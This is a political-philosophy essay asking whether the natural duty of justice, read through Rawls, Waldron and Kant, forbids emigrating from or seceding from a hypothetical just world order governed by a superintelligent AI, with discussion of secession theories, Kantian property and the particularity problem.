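# Does the natural duty of justice forbid leaving a just superintelligent order?

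## What is the argument against leaving?

The natural duty of justice is a moral duty to support just institutions, which people have whether or not they agreed to it or benefited from the institutions. Philosophers use the idea to explain what people owe to the state they live in. Most people never agreed to join their state, so it is hard to base their duties on a promise. A theory of natural duty instead holds that a person has to do her part in the courts, taxes and laws around her if they are just.

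If everyone must support just institutions, then, awkwardly, someone who leaves a just state seems to do wrong, even if nobody ever asked her whether she wanted to belong to it. By the same reasoning, nobody could rightly leave a just world government, including one in which an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human makes the rules.

The best-known statement of the duty is in *A Theory of Justice* by the philosopher John Rawls (1999; first published in 1971). The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1993) defended it against its critics in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, using Immanuel Kant's claim that people who cannot avoid living side by side must submit to common law. But Waldron's paper does not discuss secession, and the political theorist Anna Stilz, who also builds on Kant, allows some secession from just states in her later work. Rawls and Waldron were also writing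 about states, not machines. The ban on leaving is therefore a conclusion drawn from these philosophers' premises that they might well have rejected.

### The premises

Applied to a world order under a superintelligence, the argument runs like this:

- A: Everyone must support just institutions that apply to them.
- B: The order is just.
- C: The order applies to those who want to leave.
- D: Leaving withholds the support they owe.
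- Conclusion: Nobody may leave.

Premise A is the argument's moral premise, and testing it means asking what the duty requires and how strong it is. Strength matters because the four premises together show only that a person who leaves fails in a duty. People sometimes have good enough reason to fail in a duty, so to conclude that nobody may leave, we must also assume that this duty outweighs any reasons the leavers have for going.

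Premise B depends on whether an order under a machine can be just in the sense the argument needs. Rawls asks for institutions that are "just, or as just as it is reasonable to expect in the circumstances", but Waldron sets aside the second half and discusses only fully just ones. Waldron also remarks that most people think an institution is just only if it is democratic, meaning that those who live under it settle disagreements about justice by some kind of vote. A superintelligence that distributes income perfectly but never holds a vote might not meet that standard.

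Premise C faces the particularity problem, the difficulty of explaining why a general duty to support just institutions ties a person to one state in particular. A harder case is a foreign power that takes over a country and then governs it justly. If the duty does not bind people to such a ruler, it is hard to see why it would bind them to a machine that took power in the same way.

Premise D depends on whether people withhold anything when they leave one just state to found another. The answer could change if only one just order exists, because people who leave it have no other existing just order to join. Kant is relevant to both premises A and D because he gives the reason for having states. Whether he thought people may leave them is a separate question.

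### Natural duties and acquired obligations

Waldron sorts theories of what people owe the state into two classes. In theories of acquired obligation, people owe the state something because of what they did, such as consenting to the government or willingly taking the benefits of other people's cooperation. In theories of natural duty, what they owe does not depend on anything they have said or done.

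Rawls calls the acquired kind "obligations" and says they have three features. They arise from voluntary acts, the rules of an institution or practice fix their content, and a person normally owes them to specific people, namely those who keep the arrangement going. His example is running for office. Nobody has to run, but whoever wins takes on the duties of the office and owes it to fellow citizens to perform them. All such obligations fall under Rawls's principle of fairness, which has two conditions: the institution must be just, and the person must have voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers.

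Natural duties have none of these marks. Rawls's examples are helping someone in danger when the risk is not excessive, not injuring people, and not causing unnecessary suffering. Never having promised not to be cruel is no excuse for cruelty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* describes someone at a bar who knows that the next person's drink is poisoned. Anyone who knew this would have to speak up, even to a stranger, because the duty comes from the other person's ability to think and suffer and not from anything that has passed between them.

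Rawls puts justice on the same list. The natural duty of justice requires people to support, and comply with, "just institutions that exist and apply to us". It also requires them to help bring about just arrangements that do not exist yet, at least when they can do so "without too much cost to ourselves". Only the second requirement has that limit. As Rawls words it, then, a person cannot refuse to support an existing just state merely because she finds it too burdensome, though she could refuse to help build a new one for that reason.

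The argument gets its force from the difference between acquired obligations and natural duties. If all political ties were acquired, many people who want to leave could say that they never acquired any. Rawls partly agrees with them. He thinks that ordinary citizens have, strictly speaking, no political obligation, because nobody can say what the binding act was or who performed it. Only people who have taken office, or who are well placed and have used the system to get ahead, owe something on that ground. An argument from acquired obligation would therefore stop the order's officials and main beneficiaries from leaving, but not most other people. The natural duty applies to everyone, whether or not they consented to it, so it seems that a person cannot escape it by withdrawing her consent.

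The phrase "apply to us" is the weak point. Waldron concedes that adding a phrase to a formula does not answer a philosophical objection. An insurgent movement can appoint officials and announce laws for a whole country, and in one sense those laws "apply" to everyone there.

### What the order would be

A superintelligent order would be a world government in which an AI far more capable than any human makes or enforces the basic rules. The concept draws on two earlier ideas, one about power and one about aims.

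In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used "singleton" for a world with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Whoever allocates territory also decides whether a region can leave with its land. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. A friendly superintelligent machine would be one if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. It might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, so discreetly that people hardly noticed it, and the inhabitants or their elected representatives might set its goals. A government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

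This definition doesn't require a singleton to be just. Bostrom says singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and he worries about bad ones because the usual protections would be missing. When a state goes wrong today, other states may overtake it or intervene, its people may copy what works elsewhere, and some of them may emigrate. A bad singleton might also be permanently stable.

The proposal about aims comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision, but there is an obvious sense in which he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in that sense his volition. People's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.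 A superintelligence built on this idea would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that the extrapolated wishes of nearly all humans might include not being turned into paperclips, while on other matters they might not agree at all. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, confused one among 60%, and that it should take less agreement to rule something out than to steer people towards something in particular.

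The gap between decision and volition is a problem for anyone who wants to leave, because a region may vote to go while the machine works out that its people would want to stay if they were better informed. Yudkowsky would not let one human overrule another in this way. In his example, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. But Yudkowsky adds that different precautions apply to machines, and he was proposing an aim for an AI rather than a theory of what makes a government just.

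OpenAI's leaders say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Governments have committed to less, though the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). A just superintelligent order is therefore still hypothetical.

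### Two groups that want to leave

Suppose a just superintelligent order governs eight billion people. A coastal region of two million people wants to leave and found its own state on its land. Another 40,000 households, scattered across the world, also want to leave. They would stay in their homes but live under their own rules. Both groups want to leave because they would rather govern themselves, and neither complains of injustice or plans to harm the order.

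"Leaving" can mean several things, and it is easy to confuse an act that looks wrong with one that may not be. A shipowner in the coastal region disobeys if she stays where she is and stops paying a tax she owes. If she sells her ships and moves somewhere the order does not govern, assuming such a place exists, she emigrates, and the land she lived on stays under the same courts. If she and her neighbours set up a new state on that land, they secede, which changes who governs everybody on it, including the neighbours who voted to stay. She refuses to help if she pays every tax and obeys every law but declines to do anything more for the order, such as coming forward as a witness when no law compels her to. She commits sabotage if she bribes the order's judges.

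Waldron's account of what an institution has to demand helps to tell these apart. Suppose an institution divides a resource justly among a set of people. Each of them must take no more than their share and accept the institution's supervision when they disagree about the shares. Everyone else has only to refrain from undermining the institution. To show that this last demand applies to everyone, Waldron imagines a rich playboy who bribes judges in a foreign country to return false verdicts, for the fun of exposing one more rotten legal system. The playboy does wrong even though he never consented to that country's laws and gained nothing from them.

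Disobedience and sabotage plainly breach these demands. Sabotage would still breach them after the coastal region had left, since the ban on undermining just institutions binds outsiders too. Emigration does not seem to breach them, because the emigrant comes under somebody else's supervision, much as a New Zealander visiting France has to obey French law while she is there. It is less clear whether refusing to help is a breach, because "support" sounds like more than compliance, but Rawls does not say how much more.

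Secession is the hard case. Seceders resemble disobedient people in that they stop accepting the order's supervision, but they resemble emigrants in that they propose to replace it with another just authority. Premise D assumes that the first resemblance matters more. If secession is closer to emigration, except that the people take their territory with them, D fails for the coastal region, and the argument shows only that the people there may not cheat or sabotage the order.

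### Two kinds of theory about secession

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* distinguishes secession by agreement, as when Norway left Sweden in 1905, from unilateral secession, which has neither the state's consent nor constitutional authorization. It is hard to see what duty a region's people would breach by leaving with the order's agreement, so the argument has to concern unilateral secession. The entry also distinguishes two meanings of "the right to secede": a mere permission, which means that the group does nothing wrong by seceding, and a claim-right, which adds a duty on others not to interfere. The claim that nobody may leave denies even the permission. Denying only the claim-right means that the state need not stand aside, but leaves open whether the group does wrong by leaving.

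Remedial theories treat secession like revolution. A group gains a claim-right to secede only as a last resort against serious and persistent injustice. Allen Buchanan, the most prominent defender of this view, counts three kinds of injustice: large-scale violations of basic human rights, unjust annexation, and a state's persistent breach of agreements to let a group govern itself within the state. The coastal region has suffered none of these, so it would have no claim-right to secede. The remedial view therefore comes close to the argument's conclusion, but it relies on the just state's legitimate jurisdiction over its people and territory rather than on each person's duty to support the state.

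Primary theories allow a right to leave even without injustice. Some give the right to nations or other distinct peoples simply because they are peoples. Others give it to any majority in part of a state's territory that wants its own state. Christopher Wellman, the leading advocate of the majority version, requires that the group be willing and able to run a functioning state and that the remaining state still be able to function after the group leaves. Critics worry that rich regions would use such a right to escape their duties to poorer ones. If the coast is not unusually rich, its two million people could probably meet Wellman's conditions, since the order would keep 99.975% of its population.

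The 40,000 households could not meet them. A family is a majority in its own house, but it cannot run a state there. It would still share fences, streams and roads with neighbours who were under the order, and no court would have authority over both sides in a dispute. Kant thought people in that position must enter a common legal order, whether they want to or not.

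## Did Kant think people may leave the state?

Kant thought that anyone may emigrate, even from a just state. He was much less sympathetic to people who want to stay and change who rules the land. He had no theory of secession, so a Kantian answer has to be put together from his views on why states exist, what is wrong with revolution and who owns the ground. Most of these are in the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals*, the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), which appeared in an older English translation as *Kant's Philosophy of Law*.

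### From freedom to property

Kant starts from one right that everybody has from birth, the right to freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* gives his definition of freedom as "independence from being constrained by another's choice", as long as it can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a universal law. This condition allows some force. If a man grips his neighbour's arm to stop her walking off, whoever pulls him away is only hindering a hindrance to freedom, which Kant counts as consistent with freedom.

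For Kant, only freedom can justify the state's use of force. Hodgson (2011) points out in *Kant on Property Rights and the State* that this makes Kant's task harder than that of most defenders of the state. He has to show that people living side by side need a state in order to be free, not just that states bring security or prosperity.

Kant can't derive ownership of external things from the right to one's own body alone. Anyone who wrenches an apple out of my hand interferes with my body, so the right to freedom already covers that case. But someone who walks across a field while its owner is in town doesn't touch her. If the field is still hers while she is away, she must have a further right, which Kant calls an acquired right. He thinks such rights must be possible, because otherwise people couldn't own things they could use for their own purposes, even though nobody's freedom requires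 that restriction.

Acquiring property is a problem because it gives other people duties they did not have before. When someone declares a field to be hers, she puts everyone else under a duty to keep off it.

### Two neighbours and a field

Kant calls a place with no laws or courts the state of nature. Ripstein (2009) finds three separate problems with it in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of his book on Kant's legal philosophy. Suppose two farmers, Ines and Karl, live in such a place, beside a meadow that belongs to nobody.

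Ines fences the meadow and sows barley. Karl, who used to graze his goats there, now has to keep them off even when Ines is away at market. Ripstein distinguishes this from the ordinary ways people obstruct each other. If Ines merely stood in the meadow, Karl would have to walk round her, but he already had a duty not to knock people over. If she bought a rare stamp that he was saving up for, he would be disappointed, but he already had to leave the stamp alone when the dealer owned it. The fence creates a new duty. That duty rests only on a unilateral will, one party's will imposed on others, and Kant denies that such a will can be a law for Karl. An omnilateral will, one that represents everyone it binds, including Karl, could bind him. It might authorise a general rule that whoever fences unowned land gets to keep it. Ines would still act on her own initiative, but she would be using a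 power that everyone had given her, and they need a legislature to give it.

Suppose they get past this and each recognises the other's ownership of a field, but nobody enforces it yet. If Karl keeps off Ines's field while she remains free to drive her cattle over his, he has put his property at her disposal. So Kant concludes that Karl has no duty to keep off until he has a guarantee that she will do the same. Even if Ines is very kind, Karl has no duty to depend on her kindness, so Kant's point differs from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes's worry that whoever keeps a bargain first will be cheated. An executive would supply the guarantee by making each of them give back what they take from the other.

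The last defect remains even if both are honest and there are police. Their boundary is a stream, and one spring the stream moves ten metres. Ines thinks the boundary moves with the water, and Karl thinks it follows the old bed. A further rule about streams might help, but somebody would have to use judgement to apply that rule too. Neither has to accept the other's judgement, so they need a court. Ripstein stresses that the court's verdict is final because it has public authority to decide for everyone, not because it can't be mistaken. By the same reasoning, a machine that never made a mistake about streams would still need that authority before its verdicts could bind Karl.

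Until all this exists, Kant calls Ines's right to the meadow provisional. She may hold the meadow in the expectation that common law will one day confirm her right, and she may resist people who try to push her off. Her right becomes conclusive when public law secures it. In Kant's view, the state mostly secures what people already hold rather than creating property from nothing.

In §8 Kant argues that if property is to be possible, an owner must be permitted to compel anyone who might dispute it with her to join her under a civil constitution. He concludes in §42 that people who cannot avoid living side by side have a duty to leave the state of nature for the civil condition, which is life under common public law with courts and enforcement. He repeats in §44 that this holds however well-disposed people are. Those who refuse do not wrong one another when they fight, because none of them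 has a secure right for the others to violate. But they do wrong in the highest degree by choosing to remain where nobody's possessions are safe from violence.

Kant also writes in §44 that if there were not even provisional property in the state of nature, there would be no obligation to leave it.

### Does a duty to enter become a duty to stay?

The duty to enter the state would be odd if it lapsed as soon as people fulfilled it. If Karl and Ines set up a court, and Karl leaves it the first time it rules against him but keeps farming next door, they again have no shared court. So for people who remain neighbours, the duty to enter is also a duty to stay. The 40,000 scattered households seem to breach it.

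But the duty doesn't require anyone to remain a neighbour. Kant adapts three commands from the Roman jurist Ulpian. The second is to wrong nobody, even if that means avoiding all society. The third is that *if* you cannot help associating with others, you must enter a society with them in which each can keep what is his. Someone who moves to the other side of the world has stopped associating with her old neighbours. She owes it to her new neighbours to live under their law, but nothing in Kant's derivation obliges her to stay where she was.

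Kant writes in §50 that every subject has the right to emigrate, because the state could not hold him back as its property. Kant's readers have mostly passed over these few lines, but Reinhardt (2021) analyses them phrase by phrase in *Das Recht der Auswanderung als vernachlässigte Begründungsaufgabe*. Reinhardt notes that the right holds for subjects of any state, with or without a vote. However, the emigrant may take only movable goods with him, and Kant even rules out selling his land and leaving with the money. The shipowner on the coast could sail away in her ships, but she would have to leave her house behind and could not sell it and take the money with her.

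Kant gives only a brief reason for the right to emigrate, which is that the state does not own its people. This leaves open whether a state could hold them back for another reason. The natural duty of justice seems to be such a reason, since an official could say, "You are not our property, but you owe these courts your support."

Reinhardt considers three ways to fill the gap. Kant's rule against using people merely as means doesn't fill it, because a state might close its borders for its subjects' own good, or for no purpose at all. The innate right to freedom doesn't fill it alone either, because it covers only what is compatible with everyone else's freedom, and people who worry about poor regions losing their doctors deny that emigration always meets that condition. She argues instead that legal relations exist only between persons. A state that held people as property would treat them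 as things, and nobody can have a legal relation with a thing, so the freedom to leave is part of what makes the relation between state and subject a legal one. On this reading, no government may weigh the right to leave against the public good. Reinhardt reports that Stilz is less strict and thinks a state may not force people to stay, but may tax those who leave so that they meet their duties to their compatriots.

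The step from holding people back to treating them as things seems too quick to me​—

a court that forbids a debtor to leave before his trial treats him as a person who owes something. Reinhardt herself does not rule out that other grounds for holding subjects back might turn up. For the argument against leaving, though, the gap matters less than it first appears. The duty that Kant derives is to live under public law with whoever is nearby, and an emigrant who settles in another state does exactly that.

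### Why the land stays behind

Kant is much less sympathetic to people who stay and reject their rulers. He thinks subjects may complain when a ruler breaks the law, for instance by taxing them unequally, but may not actively resist. He argues that if the constitution gave some body the right to resist the supreme power, that body would need at least as much power and would have to judge when resistance was right. It would then be the supreme power itself, which contradicts the assumption that something else was. According to Varden's *Kant on Political Obligations*, Kant also wants improvement to come through reform because the violent overthrow of even a defective constitution passes through a moment in which no rightful condition exists.

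Secession differs from overthrow because it need not interrupt the law. If the coastal region left, the order would go on governing everyone else, and new courts could open in the coastal towns on the morning the old ones closed. The point about the last word is harder to answer. If the coast may decide when the order's authority over it ends, then the coast was the highest authority there all along. And if 1.4 million people vote to go and 600,000 vote to stay, the majority puts the minority under new rulers, though no law binding both groups has authorised it. That looks like Ines's fence on a larger scale. Kant never discusses such a vote, so this is an extrapolation, but it stays close to his reasoning.

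The coast might answer that the order was once imposed in the same way. Kant would reject this. He says subjects should obey the existing legislative power, "be its origin what it may", because until a common will unites them there is no people with authority to judge. But if the secession succeeded, the same rule would require everyone on the coast, including the 600,000, to obey the new state.

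Kant also calls the sovereign the supreme proprietor of the land. Reinhardt explains that supreme ownership is an idea that represents everyone's private holdings as united under one public owner, and does not make the fields the ruler's private property. But Kant sees the plots as parts of a legal whole, and holds that each owner's title is conclusive only within it. He denies that a country is merely the sum of its private plots. If it were, two million coastal people could leave and take theirs with them.

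*Kant, Political Justification and Unilateral Secession*, a paper listed by the European Consortium for Political Research, argues against unilateral secession on Kantian grounds. It says that remedial and primary theories of secession both assume that a right to rule people is equivalent to a right to control territory, and that territorial rights rest on property rights which exist independently of political society. Kant thinks the first assumption needs an explanation and rejects the second. In his view, no individual or group has a conclusive right to territory except inside a political society, so a group cannot take such a right with it when it leaves. The paper allows unilateral secession under some conditions, which it describes as those where the political society has dissolved and returned to the state of nature.

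This view is stricter than Buchanan's remedial theory, unless rights violations on the scale he has in mind already amount to dissolution. It also doesn't depend on premise D. On this account, the seceders do wrong by claiming land that they hold conclusively only under the law they are rejecting, whether or not they are also withholding support. The objection therefore disappears if the order's own legislature lets the coast leave.

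Another Kantian worry is that secession removes the common court. If the coast and its neighbours quarrel over fishing grounds after the split, no court has final authority over both, and the three defects return along the new border. Varden reports that Kant expected only provisional justice between states. This is a real drawback of secession, but every existing border has it too, and Kant did not conclude that states must merge into one.

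### When does the duty apply?

The duty binds only people who cannot avoid one another, so it does not bind a hermit whom nobody ever meets. This exception is narrow because the Earth's surface is limited, a fact Kant himself uses to argue that law has to extend beyond single states. The coast could hardly claim the exception while it fished the same waters and traded in the same ports, but a settlement too far away for any contact could.

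What counts as a civil condition also matters. Kant wants separate legislative, executive and judicial powers, and he calls a government despotic if it both makes and executes the laws. In *Theory and Practice* (1793) he bases a lawful state on the freedom of its members as human beings, their equality as subjects and their independence as citizens. Do people still have a duty to obey a government that falls short of these standards?

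Varden describes four camps among Kant's interpreters. Some bring him close to Hobbes and stress his ban on revolution. Others find in him something like John Locke's view that the state exists to protect rights people had before there was a state. A third group follows Jean-Jacques Rousseau and treats the citizens' part in lawmaking as essential. Varden sides with the fourth camp, the liberal republicans, who include Ripstein. They tend to agree that political obligations exist only above a minimum threshold, but they disagree about what the threshold includes. Varden thinks that for Kant it doesn't include democracy.

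She also doubts that the question always has a yes-or-no answer. A mostly lawful state can contain pockets of despotism or plain violence, sometimes organised by the state itself. When Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery, he broke American law, and Varden finds it absurd to call that revolution. In her view, people in such a pocket who have to lie or use force to protect themselves do not wrong anyone in particular. They still do wrong in Kant's formal sense, and this is part of the burden that oppression puts on them. They should also help to repair the institutions when they get a real chance. This view would excuse a good deal of disobedience, but it would not give anyone a title to territory.

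Someone still has to judge whether the threshold has been met. Suppose the coast calls the order despotic because one machine makes the laws, enforces them and decides every case. The order's court rules that the powers are separate enough and that its verdict is final. If the coast must accept the verdict, the threshold protects nobody. If it may reject the verdict, it is acting on what seems right to it, which is how Kant describes the state of nature. Some cases may be clear enough to need no judge, and slavery is surely one. But a dispute about whether a machine's functions are properly separated does need a judge, and Kant offers no neutral party to settle it.

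### A duty to stay in the state of nature?

Slenzok and Trzcionka (2025), in *Kant and the Duty to Stay in the State of Nature*, think the derivation fails much earlier. They argue that Kant's premises, if anything, imply that people should not enter the state.

They begin with provisional property. Following the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, they hold that one person has a right only if somebody else has a matching duty. But Kant says that in the state of nature nobody has to keep off what others possess unless they give him a guarantee. Karl therefore has no duty that matches Ines's provisional right to the meadow, so she has no such right. If so, there is no provisional property, and Kant's own remark in §44 implies that there is then no obligation to leave the state of nature.

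Defenders of Kant reply that Ines, by claiming the meadow, commits herself to a system that protects everyone's claims. Slenzok and Trzcionka answer that any enforceable right created by her claim would already be a conclusive property right, which Kant says she can't have yet. This answer seems to confuse a right that Karl keep off the meadow with a right that he come before a judge with her to settle whose meadow it is. The second right has a valid matching duty, and Ines can have it without yet owning anything conclusively. Kant also gives provisional possession more substance than they allow, since he says in §6 that disturbing the first occupier's use of a piece of land wrongs him.

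They next argue that the state can't create property either, because nobody really owns anything if there is a supreme proprietor above him. The argument works only if supreme ownership is a rival title to the same land, and on Reinhardt's reading it isn't.

Slenzok and Trzcionka's remaining argument, from the innate right to freedom, is more persuasive. The complaint against Ines was that she imposed a duty on Karl by her own will. But legislators are people too, and they impose duties on millions. They can change the rules tomorrow, and Kant himself exempts the head of state from coercion. Slenzok and Trzcionka compare this with a stateless society in which people contract with private judges, whose rulings bind only those who chose them. Other judges adopt the better rulings, and common rules gradually spread. They admit that some imposition remains, since a newcomer who insists on driving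 on the left where everyone else drives on the right may be punished, though he never agreed to the convention. But they think there is less imposition than under a state, and infer a prima facie duty to stay in the state of nature, which holds unless stronger reasons defeat it. The inference also assumes that such conventions would arise and last without a state. They concede that the state might still be better if rival judges went to war with one another, and that philosophy alone can't settle whether that would happen.

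Some of Kant's readers would object that innate right alone already requires public law. Suppose Ines and Karl, who own nothing, meet on a dark path. Each believes that the other is attacking and raises a stick, and both act in good faith on their right to defend themselves. Ripstein says that in the state of nature, the question of who was the aggressor has no answer beyond what seems right to each of them. If one of them is hurt, no compensation can be enforced either, because nobody has conclusive title to anything that could be handed over. So even people without property would benefit from a court.

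It is less clear whether they would have a *duty* to set up a state. Ripstein denies that any direct argument leads from innate right to the civil condition, and he brings the body under public law only after property has made the state necessary. Vujeva argues similarly in *Freedom, property rights and the state* that the state is already needed to safeguard innate freedom, but that without property, entering it might be only a rule of prudence. If Ripstein and Vujeva are right, the reply from innate right is not enough on its own, and Kant's case still needs provisional property.

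But the dark path case exposes a weakness in the stateless alternative. Private judges step in only when both parties want them to, and Ines and Karl are strangers with no contract. If Ines may drag Karl before a judge he never chose, they have a court with compulsory authority, which is most of what Kant meant by the civil condition. If she may not, Karl can leave their dispute unsettled. Slenzok and Trzcionka define the state as a monopoly of legitimate force, and note that Kant's own definition is looser, a union of many people under laws of right. A network of courts that could summon everyone might fit Kant's definition but not theirs. They would then have shown that the civil condition need not be a monopoly, but people would still have a duty to enter it.

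This reverses which of the two groups has the harder case for leaving. The coast gains little from Slenzok and Trzcionka's argument, because it would only replace one legislature with another. Kant's argument counts most strongly against the scattered households' plan, but they gain more from Slenzok and Trzcionka, who would let them live among their neighbours under judges they chose. The households would still have to follow shared rules, such as driving on the right, and answer to some judge if a neighbour under the order's courts complained about a fence.

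## How can a duty to all just institutions bind people to one of them?

Kant's argument implies that Ines and Karl need a common judge, but it doesn't settle which one if there is an honest court at the top of their valley and another at the bottom. The natural duty of justice leaves the same question open on a larger scale. Several states may be just, yet most people think they owe their taxes and obedience to one of them. This is the particularity problem, and unless it has a solution, there is no reason to accept premise C, that the order applies to the people who want to leave.

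### Britons, New Zealanders and philosophers

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objects, in a passage that Waldron quotes, that the natural duty does not explain why the British should owe anything special to British institutions. Waldron restates the objection using New Zealand and France. If both countries are just, the duty requires New Zealanders to support New Zealand's courts, but it seems to require the French to support those courts too, and for the same reason. Theories of acquired obligation avoid this difficulty. A New Zealander who has promised her fellow citizens to keep their laws, or has benefited for years because they kept them, has a tie to New Zealand that she does not have to France.

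Rawls limits the duty to institutions that "apply to us", which raises the question of what makes an institution apply to someone. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons (1979) imagines that some people in Montana set up an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers. It circulates papers, creates jobs and pays special unemployment benefits, all strictly according to justice, and philosophers fund it through their dues. When it expands eastward, Simmons gets a letter asking him to pay. The Institute applies to him in a weak sense, because he is a philosopher. But he thinks he has no duty to pay: "People cannot simply force institutions on me, no matter how just".

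Simmons then makes the Institute more like a state. Social pressure has forced all philosophers onto a reservation in Gary, Indiana. The Institute now collects its dues by force, and a squad of "hard-nosed Kantians" punishes plagiarism and modal fallacies. The residents resent this at first but come to think the Institute has a right to do it. Children born on the reservation count as philosophers until they give up the contemplative life and leave. The Institute applies to these children territorially, which is how states apply to most of their citizens. Simmons still sees no duty to comply, because being born somewhere is not something a person does. He thinks residents acquire that duty only if the Institute applies to them in what he calls the strong sense, which requires that they consent to the rules, take office or willingly accept substantial benefits.

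So he thinks Rawls faces a dilemma. If "apply" is meant in the territorial sense, just institutions apply to everyone in the country, but no duty to comply follows. If it is meant in the strong sense, a duty does follow, but only for people who already have an acquired obligation, so the natural duty adds nothing.

Simmons accepts a natural duty to support just institutions and help create them, at least when this is not very inconvenient. But he thinks people owe this to just institutions everywhere, and that the ones at home are merely the easiest to help. He compares it to the duty to help people in need. Someone's being nearby is a good practical reason to help him first, but it doesn't give him a stronger claim to help. If Simmons is right, the argument against leaving fails here, because seceders would owe the state they left no more than they owed any other just state, and they could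 keep giving that much from outside.

### One cake, five children

Waldron answers Dworkin first, starting with principles of justice before turning to states. In his example, a father named Hobbes has five children and one cake, and decides that everyone should have an equal slice. Calvin, a neighbour's child watching over the fence, points out that "everyone" includes him. Hobbes replies that he meant each of his own children. Waldron calls a principle like this range-limited, because it settles claims only among a stated set of people. Calvin may complain that the limit is arbitrary, and sometimes such a complaint would be right. But his complaint would be much weaker if the neighbour had already served cake on the other side of the fence, or if the neighbourhood had a rule that parents serve their own cake to their own children.

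New Zealand's tax and welfare rules have a limited range too, since they balance the claims of people in New Zealand against one another and leave out the claims of people in France. But this limit needs a defence that takes the people outside it into account. Waldron remarks that the poorest person in New Zealand was considerably better off than most people in Bangladesh, and he is uneasy about demanding more for New Zealand's poor in the name of justice as though Bangladeshis did not exist.

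Waldron's defence starts from Kant's duty to enter the civil condition and adds an order of priority. In principle all human beings share the Earth, but people come into conflict with their near neighbours first. They can't wait until every possible conflict in the world has arisen and settle them all at once, so they should settle the conflicts they already have, on terms that are just between them. They should then extend or rethink the settlement as they come to deal with people further away, which makes limits of range provisional. Waldron uses "territory" for any area within which people have to settle their conflicts if they are to have a stable system for using resources.

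Waldron later turned this into a general rule for dividing the world into states. *The Principle of Proximity* (Waldron 2011) proposes that people should form political communities with those physically close to them, especially those they would otherwise be likely to fight. He is arguing against the view that a state should unite people who already share a culture, language or religion. Neighbours quarrel so often, and about so many things, that they need the dense and complicated law of a state, though law can also regulate conflicts at a distance. On this principle, two hostile villages on one river have more reason to share a government than two friendly villages on different continents.

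### What insiders owe

Someone has to apply a principle, so people need an institution to administer it. Suppose a court administers the rule that Ines and Karl may each take half the water from a spring. They have to keep to their halves and also accept the court's supervision, because they may disagree about what half means in a dry year. Karl can tell a passer-by who offers an opinion to mind her own business, but he can't say that to an official of the court.

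Waldron uses these demands to explain what "apply" means. A person is an insider to an institution if part of its point is to do justice to some claim of hers, among all the claims it deals with. Insiders have to keep to their shares, accept supervision and avoid undermining the institution. Everyone else is an outsider and has only the last of these duties. Citizenship does not determine who is an insider. If a French company does business in New Zealand and a court there rules justly on its claim, the company has to accept the ruling as a New Zealander would.

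Dworkin considered a simpler answer, that Britons merely have more opportunities to help British institutions, but rejected it because it misses the intimacy of the tie between citizens and their institutions. Waldron also rejects it, and his own answer does not depend on opportunity. A rich Parisian with friends in Wellington might do more for New Zealand's courts than most New Zealanders could, but she would still be an outsider, because the courts are not there to settle her claims. Waldron concedes that his theory does not explain part of what people feel for their country. After years in the United States he was still fiercely loyal to New Zealand, including its sports teams, and he suspects that such feelings have to do with nation and birth. He adds that theories of consent and fairness explain them even less well.

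Waldron answers Dworkin by describing two relations in which people can stand to a just state and explaining, without bringing in a promise, why one is more demanding than the other. He takes the range for granted, though he sees that people can dispute it. He says in a footnote that if a Bangladeshi interferes with New Zealand's institutions in order to replace them with a just scheme that counts Bangladeshi claims as well, perhaps nobody is entitled to condemn the interference. So he makes some allowance for outsiders who want to get in, but none for insiders who want to leave.

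### The *Rainbow Warrior*

Waldron uses a real case to argue, in part, that outsiders have a duty at all. In 1985 French agents bombed the *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, killing one activist. Greenpeace had used the ship to harass French nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The New Zealand police caught the agents directly responsible, who pleaded guilty to manslaughter. The bombing would have been wrong even if New Zealand had had no legal system, so Waldron sets it aside and considers what France did next. On his account, French officials were unhelpful to the police, and many people believed that they urged the agents to lie in court. After the convictions, France persuaded the British and American governments to put economic pressure on New Zealand to release the agents.

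Suppose the officials did wrong in obstructing New Zealand's courts. They had never promised to respect them, and they had probably gained nothing from New Zealand's laws. Waldron concludes that only a duty everyone has towards just institutions everywhere can explain the wrong. He acknowledges that the French police could have counted on New Zealand's help in earlier murder and terrorism cases, so the officials may also have failed to return a favour.

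Tunick (1998), in *The Scope of Our Natural Duties*, is unconvinced. The French officials thought they were protecting people who had defended France's right to test its weapons, so they could deny that they were obstructing *justice*. It is disputed whether they told anyone to lie, and lying is wrong even when it doesn't obstruct justice. He finds it easier to condemn the playboy who bribes foreign judges for fun, but he explains that case differently too. If a bribed judge frees a drug dealer who then has his informers killed, the playboy helped cause avoidable deaths, which is wrong whether or not the court was just.

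Tunick's explanation fits the drug dealer but fits other bribes less well. Suppose the playboy bribes the judge in the dispute over the moving stream, and Karl gets ten metres of land that an honest judge would have given to Ines. Either rule about streams would have been just, so Karl's having the strip is not bad in itself. Ines has lost something only because the existence of a just court entitled her to an honest verdict, so it is hard to describe the harm without mentioning the institution.

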